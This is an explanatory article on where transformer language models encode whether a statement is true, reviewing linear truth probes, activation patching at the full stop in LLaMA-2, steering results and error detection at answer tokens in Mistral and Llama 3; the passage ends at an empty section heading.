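# Where transformer language models represent whether a statement is true: layers, token positions and attention heads

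## Layers, token positions and the methods that compare them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate numbers it produces are called activations. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups showed that a simple classifier, given only the activations from a statement the model has just processed, can often distinguish true statements from false ones. Such a classifier is called a truth probe. Its accuracy depends considerably on where in the network the activations come from. Researchers have since tried to find where the activations for true and false statements differ most clearly, and to determine whether the model uses the difference there. The interest is partly practical, because anyone who builds a lie detector of this kind has to choose which activations to read.

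### The grid of activations

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They split text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and look up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the list at every token position. These revised lists, called activation vectors, form a grid with one row per layer and one column per token position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In that model, the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one, so it fills 256 cells with slightly over a million numbers. Saying where a model represents truth means singling out some of these cells.

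A layer adds to the vector below it and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total in a column the name residual stream: the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, and leaving aside some rescaling the update reads

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

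What one layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. A truth signal that arises at layer 12 may therefore still be readable at layer 25, even if no layer in between has acted on it, so the layer where a probe performs best is not necessarily the layer that produced the signal.

The feed-forward block works on one column at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that these blocks often do the work of retrieving facts. Attention moves information between columns. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i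 as

output at i = sum over j ≤ i of a(i,j) · x(j) · W

Here x(j) is the vector at position j in the layer below, W is a matrix the head has learned, and the weights a(i,j), which add up to 1, set how much the head takes from each position. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory on this fact and notes that hybrid models are the exception, because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

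The condition j ≤ i in the formula is causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Models have different numbers of layers, so layer numbers are hard to compare across models. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, gives a rough common scale. Layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B and layer 36 of 96 in GPT-3 all have a relative depth of 0.375. However, models with different numbers of layers may not perform the same steps at the same relative depth.

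### One sentence, token by token

The sentences "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Poland." first differ at the seventh token. Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the activations at the first six tokens are identical in both runs at every layer. A classifier that reads only the activations at "Paris" or "in" therefore cannot tell the true sentence from the false one. Those activations can still hold information useful for judging the statement. At "Paris" the model may retrieve the fact that the city is French, and by "in" it will probably have "France" as its most likely next word. But that is a prediction about the text, made before there is a complete claim to compare it with.

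The "France" column is the first that can hold the truth value, but its bottom row cannot, because the embedding of "France" is the same in every sentence. An attention head first has to copy information about Paris from a column to the left, and then some component has to compare that information with France.

The full stop has the same embedding after a true statement as after a false one, so any difference between the two at this position comes from attention. A head could copy information about whether the statement is true that was already computed at "France", or heads could copy information about the city and the country separately for later layers to compare at the full stop. A probe at the full stop would succeed in either case. The advantage of probing there is that the statement is complete, whereas at "France" it could still continue with "and has no river".

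Poulis and colleagues read the final token on the grounds that causal attention ensures this position has gathered information from the whole input. Causal attention makes this possible but does not guarantee it, so it has to be tested. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found signs that LLaMA-2 represents a statement's truth at the punctuation mark that ends it.

The argument about the first six columns holds exactly for matched pairs, but a real dataset can be unbalanced. If most of its statements about Asian cities are false, a probe at the city's name will beat chance by detecting the city's continent. Good performance in a column too early to hold the truth value therefore suggests a problem with the dataset.

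### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear truth probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector h comes from one cell of the grid, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the probe's estimate that the statement is true. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is about 0.88. Moving h along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged, which is why researchers call w the truth direction. They usually train a separate probe for each layer and position they want to compare. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one for each attention head, using the head's output before it is added to the stream.

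A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred statements perfectly, even a random one, so only its performance on held-out statements is informative. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a further check, the control task, which measures how well the probe does when the labels are shuffled. Linear probes tend to do much worse on shuffled labels than on real ones. Nonlinear probes often do nearly as well on shuffled labels, which suggests that they memorize. This is one reason work on truth has mostly used linear probes.

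There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the probabilities p fit the training labels as well as possible. The other method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark point out that the two methods can disagree when some other feature overlaps with truth. Suppose that every vector has just two numbers and equals t·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1), where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and f is an unrelated feature, +3 or −3 equally often in both groups. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along (1, 0), which is the truth direction. This direction classifies poorly because the score is t + f, and f is large enough to determine its sign. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which classifies perfectly because f cancels out and the score is t alone. However,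 adding (1, −1) to a vector changes f as well as t, so a direction that classifies better can be less accurate as an estimate of the direction the model uses for the feature. For test data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means with the inverse of the covariance matrix, which removes the interference from the classification and leaves the direction itself unchanged.

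Most of the experiments use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as their metric. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

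A value near 0 means that nearly every false statement scores higher than nearly every true one. Unlike a probe with a value near 0.5, such a probe separates the two groups very well but has the labels reversed, so flipping the sign of w would turn 0 into 1. Poulis and colleagues found such values when they applied certain early-layer probes to statements containing "not".

AUROC also depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on their values. If two true statements score 0.99 and 0.98 and two false ones score 0.97 and 0.96, the AUROC is 1, but a detector that accepts everything above 0.5 would accept all four. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists for that dataset, but someone still has to find it, and it may not work on another dataset.

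### What a successful probe might be reading

A high probe score at a given layer and token position shows that a linear boundary can largely separate true from false statements there, but the difference it detects may be something other than truth, such as how probable the text is. "The city of Paris is in France" is a far more likely string in training text than "The city of Paris is in Poland", so a probe trained on statements like these could do well by detecting how expected the last word was. Token position doesn't rule this out, because the statement's truth and the expectedness of its last word both first become available to the model at that word.

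Truth and probability often disagree in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability of any country to France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gives it. It was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. A probe that tracked probability would therefore do well on the plain statements but worse than chance on the negated ones.

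Marks and Tegmark also trained probes only on a dataset of 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes were accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but fell below chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Probes trained on factual statements generalized much better, so they must pick up something besides probability. Other correlates of truth are harder to exclude. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", and a probe that detected close association between a city and a country would also pass many of these tests.

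### Decoding a signal and showing that the model uses it

Even if a probe can decode truth at the full stop, the model may not use that information there. The probe is a separate classifier that the experimenter fits afterwards, and it plays no part in the model's computation. After "The city of Paris is in Poland. The weather today is", a probe may well be able to decode that the first sentence is false, even if this has no effect on the model's prediction of the next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output, so it quite likely contains information the model doesn't use. To find out what the model uses, experimenters have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

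Activation patching does this by moving activations from one run to another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second with the vector in one cell replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every cell produces a map of the grid. The map traces whatever differs between the two prompts, which is the landmark in this example but would be the language if an English prompt were paired with its Italian translation.

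Marks and Tegmark adapted the method to truth. Their prompt contains two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true. They copied vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one cell at a time, and recorded the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

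A strong effect in such a map shows that the cell carries something the answer depends on, but it takes the cell's position or a probe to suggest what that is. For example, overwriting the bottom cell of the "Chicago" column amounts to retyping the word, so it will change the answer even though no truth value can exist at that point. Overwriting the top cell of the last column also changes the answer, because it pastes in the finished one.

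Weak effects are ambiguous too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the answer needs two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing. If either component is enough, knocking out one does nothing, because the other still supplies the answer. They therefore distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it, and restoring and knocking out can pick out different components. *PatchLens* (2026), a teaching tool for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, which seems too quick.

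Steering changes activations without a second run. The experimenter adds a vector v, often a truth direction, to the activations at chosen places:

h(steered) = h + α·v

The number α sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark scale v so that adding it once moves the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one, and then check whether the model labels false statements TRUE. Li and colleagues add vectors to a small set of attention heads while the model writes its answer, scaling each vector by how much that head's activations normally vary. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has some influence on it. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector may disturb several features at once, or act through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Steering is therefore better evidence that a direction can change the output than that the model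 normally relies on it.

### Statement truth and answer correctness

The experiments also differ in what they try to detect. Marks and Tegmark study the truth of statements. They give the model complete sentences and label each one true or false according to the facts, so the labels are the same for every model. They explicitly exclude question answering. Under their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

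Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, study the correctness of a model's answers. They ask a model for, say, the capital of Connecticut, let it reply at any length, and mark the reply right or wrong by comparing it with "Hartford". Different models make different mistakes, so the labels depend on the model and each model needs its own dataset.

When the target is whether the model's own reply is correct, causal masking prevents a probe at the last token of the question from using any information from the reply. The probe can still beat chance because some questions are easier for the model than others, but it cannot distinguish a right reply from a wrong one when both are sampled from the same model for the same question. Orgad and colleagues criticize earlier detectors that read this position for this reason, and instead read the exact answer tokens, which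 are those whose change would alter whether the reply is correct.

The study by Li and colleagues falls somewhere between the two. It uses 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and the model whose heads they probe reads answers it did not write. A separate test is needed to show whether a head that distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones in these pairs would also flag the model's own mistakes.

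## The full stop after a statement: patching experiments on LLaMA-2

Researchers commonly read truth probes at the final punctuation mark, largely because of an experiment by Marks and Tegmark. Their paper appeared in October 2023, and a revised version followed at a conference in 2024. In the revised version, they first identify which activations influence whether a model classifies a statement as true or false, then train probes on one group of those activations. They use the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in July 2023. The first version also covers the older LLaMA-13B. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the same position. In 2026, Poulis and colleagues cite the paper when they read the final full stop in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

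### The statements

Marks and Tegmark generated most of their statements from templates and kept them simple, so that the models would probably have learned which ones are true. The main dataset has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", about cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so statements ending in "China" are true about as often as they are false. The city alone or the country alone is therefore little help to a probe in predicting whether a statement is true.

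The other templates give 354 statements about Spanish vocabulary, which Marks checked by hand, and two sets of 1,980 comparisons between number words, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Adding "not" to the statements about cities and vocabulary produces a negated version of each set. Other statements are conjunctions of two city statements. Each half is true with probability 1/√2, so that both are true with probability 1/2, which balances the dataset while keeping the two halves independent. The harder test sets come from other researchers. The largest has 31,960 statements such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish."

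### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

In their patching experiment, Marks and Tegmark copied vectors one at a time from the run with "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into the run with Chicago in its place. The labelled examples at the start of the prompt make TRUE or FALSE the natural next word, so the score for each swap is

log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

If the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.2 and FALSE 0.6, this comes to about −1.1. A swap that exchanged the two probabilities would raise it to about 1.1.

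Swaps had a strong effect in three regions of the grid. The first covers the city's name, where the vectors probably identify the city. The second covers the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. When Marks and Tegmark passed vectors from this region of LLaMA-13B straight to the model's output layer, the top words were "true", "True" and "TRUE", so the vectors already encoded the answer in a form ready for output. The third region, the one that matters for probing, covers the statement's last word and its full stop. In LLaMA-2-13B it runs from layer 8 to layer 14 of 40, a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.35.

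Both runs have the same text in this middle region, so a swap there can only change the answer if attention has already brought in information about the city. The region also comes where the claim is complete, but before the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore proposed that the model computes the statement's truth value here and stores it at the token that closes the clause. The region's upper limit also fits this proposal. If attention has already carried the truth value from the full stop to later positions by about layer 14, a swap at a higher layer comes too late to change the answer, even though a probe may still find the truth value there.

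Patching alone can't confirm this proposal, because a swap replaces the whole vector, and the vector at a full stop may contain much more than a truth value. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers as decoders to write out a sentence given only the vector at its full stop. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, at five layers of each. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence like "The spy helped the poet" exactly at all five layers, including the first. They usually reproduced more than half of the longer sentences with varied syntax word for word.

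If the full stop in LLaMA-2 is similar, copying its vector from the Toronto run also copies information about the word "Toronto", and the model could work out the truth value later, at the end of the prompt. The patching map would look much the same in that case. McCoy and colleagues note that their decoders show only what the vectors contain, not whether the model uses it, so their result does not settle which account is right. Settling that requires a narrower intervention than swapping the whole vector.

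### The last word, the full stop and the 70B model

The middle region covers two columns, the last word and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes encoded which word it was instead of whether the statement was true. The residual stream over "Canada" starts from the embedding of "Canada", so all statements ending in that word have something in common there, whether they are true or false. The full stop has the same embedding in every statement and adds no such variation. This is a good practical reason to probe the full stop, but it doesn't show that the truth value first arises there.

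Marks and Tegmark projected activations at the full stop onto the two directions of greatest variance, and true and false statements from the simple datasets formed visibly distinct groups. After they removed the first few such directions, a linear probe could extract almost no information about truth. In LLaMA-13B, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with at least 92% accuracy, although the two kinds of statement share almost no words.

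The patching maps are less uniform. The middle region appears for both city statements and Spanish vocabulary in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, but only for city statements in LLaMA-2-70B. Marks and Tegmark call the largest model's behaviour context-dependent and do not explain it. The region may be missing because attention heads at the end of the prompt take the information directly from the words of the statement. A map made with one kind of statement may not hold for another kind in the same model. A probe at the full stop can still work when the middle region is missing.

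### Adding a truth vector

To test the proposal more narrowly, Marks and Tegmark left the vectors in place and added a truth direction to them. In the first version of the paper, they ended the prompt with each Spanish vocabulary statement. If the statement was false, they added the direction to every vector in the middle region and checked whether the model moved towards TRUE; if it was true, they subtracted the direction. Since most of the directions came from city statements, they also tested whether a direction learned on one topic affects verdicts on another.

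They report the result as a normalized indirect effect. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements,

effect = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises D for the false ones to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

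In the final version, the difference of means from the city statements has an effect of 0.77 on false statements in LLaMA-2-13B, while a direction fitted to the same statements by logistic regression has an effect of 0.13. This is consistent with the idea that the direction that classifies best is not necessarily the one the model uses. Comparing the probes by accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

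The first version also has results for LLaMA-13B:

| Training data and method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| City statements, difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| City statements and their negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| City statements and their negations, difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
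| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Values above 1 are overshoots, in which the model predicts FALSE more strongly for steered true statements than for ordinary false ones. In the strongest case, steering changed the model's average prediction from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92% probability.

These effects are large, but so is the intervention. A single addition is enough for the probe to score the average false statement like the average true one, and Marks and Tegmark add the direction at seven successive layers. Unless the layers in between counteract them, these additions accumulate and push the activations well outside the range for ordinary statements. The experiment shows that the model's verdict responds to this direction at these positions, but it doesn't reliably measure how strongly the verdict depends on it in normal use.

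Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, reused the intervention on LLaMA-2-13B but measured a different outcome. Their prompts call a premise correct or incorrect, then do the same for a hypothesis that depends on it. The premise might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis an answer about when its days are shortest. The researchers shifted the vectors in layers 8 to 14 at the word "correct" or "incorrect" after the premise, and at the full stop after that word, then measured a truth probe's output at the hypothesis.

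Making the premise look false lowered the probability the probe assigned to hypotheses that followed from it, and raised the probability for hypotheses that the premise contradicted. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the largest was only about ten percentage points. So what the model stores around the full stop seems to affect how it treats later statements, though most of that treatment must depend on something else.

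### Truth, close association or likely text

The steering results do not establish what the direction represents. A true city statement pairs a city with a closely associated country, so a probe trained on such statements might detect the association instead of truth. Negated statements help distinguish the two, because "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true even though Paris and Japan are not closely associated. In LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for plain and negated city statements were roughly at right angles, while those for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite.

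They considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only a separate feature for each topic that happens to match truth within that topic. It might have several truth directions, one for each kind of statement. Or it might have a single truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. They favour the last explanation, and a small calculation shows how it would work.

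Suppose each vector is the sum of t·T and a·A, where T is the truth direction and A is the association direction. The number t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a is +1 when the city and country belong together and −1 when they don't. In plain statements a equals t, so the true average minus the false average is 2(T + A). In negated statements a is the opposite of t, so the difference is 2(T − A). The dot product of T + A and T − A is the squared length of T minus the squared length of A, so these two differences are at right angles when T and A are equally long. They point in roughly opposite directions when A is much longer and in roughly the same direction when T is much longer. This fits the change from opposite directions for plain and negated statements in early layers to similar directions in later ones. If the dataset contains both kinds of statement in equal numbers,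 the association cancels and the difference is 2T.

Training on both kinds of statement increased the steering effect. For the difference of means in LLaMA-13B, it rose from 0.72 to 0.95 on false statements and from 1.28 to 1.41 on true ones. If the model's verdicts depended only on association, this training should have removed most of the effect. The increase is probably the best evidence in the paper that the middle region contains something closer to truth than to association.

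The evidence against the likely-text explanation is weaker. As classifiers, the truth probes clearly detect more than probability, since probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset of nonfactual text do poorly where truth and probability do not match. Such mismatches also occur without negation. For example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

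Truth and probability are harder to tell apart in the steering test. When directions are computed as a difference of means, those from the "likely" dataset have almost as much effect on false statements as those from true and false statements, at 0.61 against 0.72 in LLaMA-13B and 0.68 against 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B. The gap is wider on true statements, at 0.60 against 1.28 and 0.59 against 0.81 respectively. Marks and Tegmark write that the "likely" directions have a much smaller effect, which is right for logistic regression, where the figures for false statements in LLaMA-13B are 0.01 against 0.52.

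The test statements add to the problem because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish vocabulary set. Making a statement seem more expected could therefore change the answers in nearly the same way as making it seem true. Steering on negated statements would have been a better test. The model's answer probably depends on several overlapping features at the full stop, including truth.

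Schouten and colleagues found another sign that truth probes respond to more than truth. They gave LLaMA-2-7B hypotheses preceded by premises made of random characters. These premises often shifted the outputs of probes trained on hypotheses alone about as much as relevant premises did.

### Summaries of sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023), which Marks and Tegmark cite as concurrent work, reports that models represent a clause's sentiment at its punctuation, as they do its truth. In this pattern, which the paper calls the summarization motif, the model gathers information about a phrase at a token that has no sentiment itself, and later positions read it from there.

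Tigges and colleagues ran their clearest test with short stories on Pythia-2.8b, a research model from EleutherAI. In each story, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preferences, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't respond by attending to different tokens.

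Swapping the whole phrase, including the comma, reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Swapping only the words reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas by 37%. So about half of the effect passed through the commas, even though a comma has nothing to do with parties.

The full stops also mattered more when more text followed them. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text, such as a remark about someone's red hat, between the preferences and the end of the story. They then divided the effect of swapping the full stops by the effect of swapping the phrases before them. This ratio was 0.29 with no extra text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. In Marks and Tegmark's prompt, only a few words separate the full stop from the answer, so if truth behaves like sentiment, their experiment may understate how much a model relies on the full stop in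 longer texts. Nobody appears to have repeated the distance test for truth.

The pattern also held in film reviews that were not written for the experiment. Tigges and colleagues used reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much. The commas' share was smaller when measured by the gap between the scores of the two answers, which fell by 71% with removal at every token and by 18% with removal only at commas. Removing random directions changed each measure by less than 1%.

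A summary position can be a word as well as a punctuation mark. For one set of reviews, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, gathered the sentiment at the noun "movie", in a sentence that followed the opinion. Two conditions seem to matter: the token comes after the relevant words, and attending to it is useful at later positions. A full stop usually meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on the model and the text.

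### Full stops in other models

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on a reasoning task. After fine-tuning, each model was at least 93% accurate at answering "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions like "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

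At one layer at a time, they set the vectors at all full stops and question marks to zero. If accuracy collapses, those vectors are necessary at that layer. They also did the reverse, setting everything except the punctuation to zero, which shows that the punctuation is sufficient if accuracy does not collapse. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's, although it was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers.

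The GPT-2 result is only partly about full stops. When Chauhan and colleagues treated the two marks separately, the full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers, while the question mark alone was sufficient in the last five. The question mark ends the example prompt, and a decoder-only model normally makes its prediction at the last token, so any token in that position would probably matter in the final layers. The full stops seem to be an intermediate step before the question mark.

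Zeroing also gives later layers a vector they never receive in normal use, so a collapse may reflect damage to the computation as well as missing information. Chauhan and colleagues therefore also swapped vectors between prompts, which is closer to what Marks and Tegmark did. They replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple" and asked the model whether Ben is purple.

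Swapping the full stop worked best at layer 4 in GPT-2. In DeepSeek the success rate started at a little over 20%, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20%. Swapping the words of the sentence lost much of its effect at about the same layers, as one would expect if the information had just moved to the full stop. Swapping the full stop had almost no effect in Gemma at any layer. So DeepSeek does use the full stop briefly, though the zeroing test showed little of this, and there is little sign that Gemma uses it at all. The models aren't entirely comparable, because Chauhan and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights but made only small adjustments to the other two.

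*Where's the Plan?* (2026) offers a comparison in newer models. It studies how models prepare the end of a rhyming line by swapping activations at the last word of the previous line and at the line break after it. It reports that swapping activations at the last word changed the rhyme in almost every model. Swapping them at the line break had no clear effect in Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, or in Gemma 3 models below 27 billion. It worked only in Gemma-3-27B, with a success rate of up to 63%. Most of these models therefore did not rely on a summary of the line at the line break, even though that is a natural place for one. The effect also follows no simple rule about size, since the largest Gemma showed it at the line break, while the largest LLaMA-2 showed it at the full stop less consistently than the smaller LLaMA-2 models.

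Much more often, the information is merely present. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token. In the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. Deleting punctuation from the input lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test with long texts. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as evidence that models store context in such tokens. But text without punctuation is also harder to parse, which could explain drops of this size.

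The full stop is a sensible first place to try a truth probe in an unfamiliar model, because the activations there usually contain a lot of information about the preceding sentence. A stronger claim is that the model represents the statement's truth at the full stop and uses that information later. This has good support for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B on short factual statements, but needs qualifying for the 70B model. Establishing it for any other model would take a new patching experiment, preferably with several kinds of statement.

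## The answer words in generated text: error detection in Mistral and Llama 3

In a short factual statement, the full stop comes right after the word that determines whether the statement is true. Chatbot replies usually continue past that word. When asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and then add several more sentences, so the last token can be far from the answer. Orgad and colleagues tested which token in such replies is best to read when predicting whether the model's own answer is correct.

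Orgad and colleagues used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. Both models are old, though researchers still use them and their close relatives for probing. The questions came from ten datasets, including trivia (TriviaQA), film roles, maths word problems, the sentiment of film reviews and sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The larger datasets supplied 10,000 replies for training and 10,000 for testing. Replies could be any length, but the models always chose the most probable next token, so each question had exactly one reply. The researchers left out refusals, which are easy to spot.

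### Finding the answer in a long reply

In the example above, "Hartford" is the exact answer, whatever the model writes afterwards, because replacing it with "Boston" makes the reply wrong, while replacing "iconic" with "old" leaves it correct. Answers often have several tokens, so Orgad and colleagues probed the first and last tokens of the answer, as well as the tokens just before and just after it.

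Orgad and colleagues used the definition of exact answer tokens mainly to check the results of an automatic procedure. If a question has a fixed set of possible answers, the procedure finds the answer with simple text rules. For open questions, it searches the reply for the reference answer. If that fails, usually because the reply is wrong, a second model (Mistral-7B-Instruct) gets up to five attempts to copy out the short answer, which must occur word for word in the reply. They dropped questions for which this didn't work. In a separate trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models successfully extracted the answers from their own replies 95% to 99% of the time.

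Text search locates most of the right answers, and a model locates most of the wrong ones. If the two methods place the end of an answer differently, a probe could learn to detect the method instead of the error. Later results suggest that any such effect is small. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to extract both right and wrong answers. Its probes for Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Orgad and colleagues reported 0.82 and 0.81, with five times as much training data.

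### Probe performance across the reply

Orgad and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for every layer and each token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. They trained the probes on the output of the feed-forward block, after early tests showed no significant difference between using this output, the residual stream or the attention heads.

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, error detection performance was high at the end of the question, declined during the reply, then peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again towards the end of the reply but stayed below the peak. This pattern appeared in nearly all the datasets and models, and middle to later layers usually gave the best results. The table gives the AUROC at four positions, using the layer that performed best on separate validation data for each position.

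| Model and dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Token after the answer | Last generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B (base), film roles | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

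The benefit of reading the answer instead of the last token varies a lot. It is 0.14 and 0.18 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only 0.02 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, and for film roles the last token does slightly better. Much of this variation probably comes from what the model writes after the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that repetition and changes of subject often spoil the activations at the final token. Its method reads the last token of the reply's first sentence, since models often state the answer there. This doesn't require a reference answer or a second model.

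Part of the peak arises because most words in a reply have no bearing on whether it is correct, so any detection method, not just a probe on activations, benefits from ignoring them. A much simpler detector uses the lowest logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of any token in the reply. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, its AUROC rises from 0.63 over the whole reply to 0.75 over the answer tokens alone. For the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, slightly above the probe's 0.84.

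Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations add to what is already visible in a model's output. They combined the text of the question and reply, token scores and agreement between repeated replies into one detector, then added a probe at the answer tokens. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the probe raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the detector also had the model's full response.

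On an open-ended task, where the models had to produce catalogue numbers of security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left almost no room for improvement. This result also suggests a risk in probing at the answer, where the activations encode which answer the model gave. A probe can learn that certain answers are usually wrong without detecting anything about truth.

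### A signal before there is an answer

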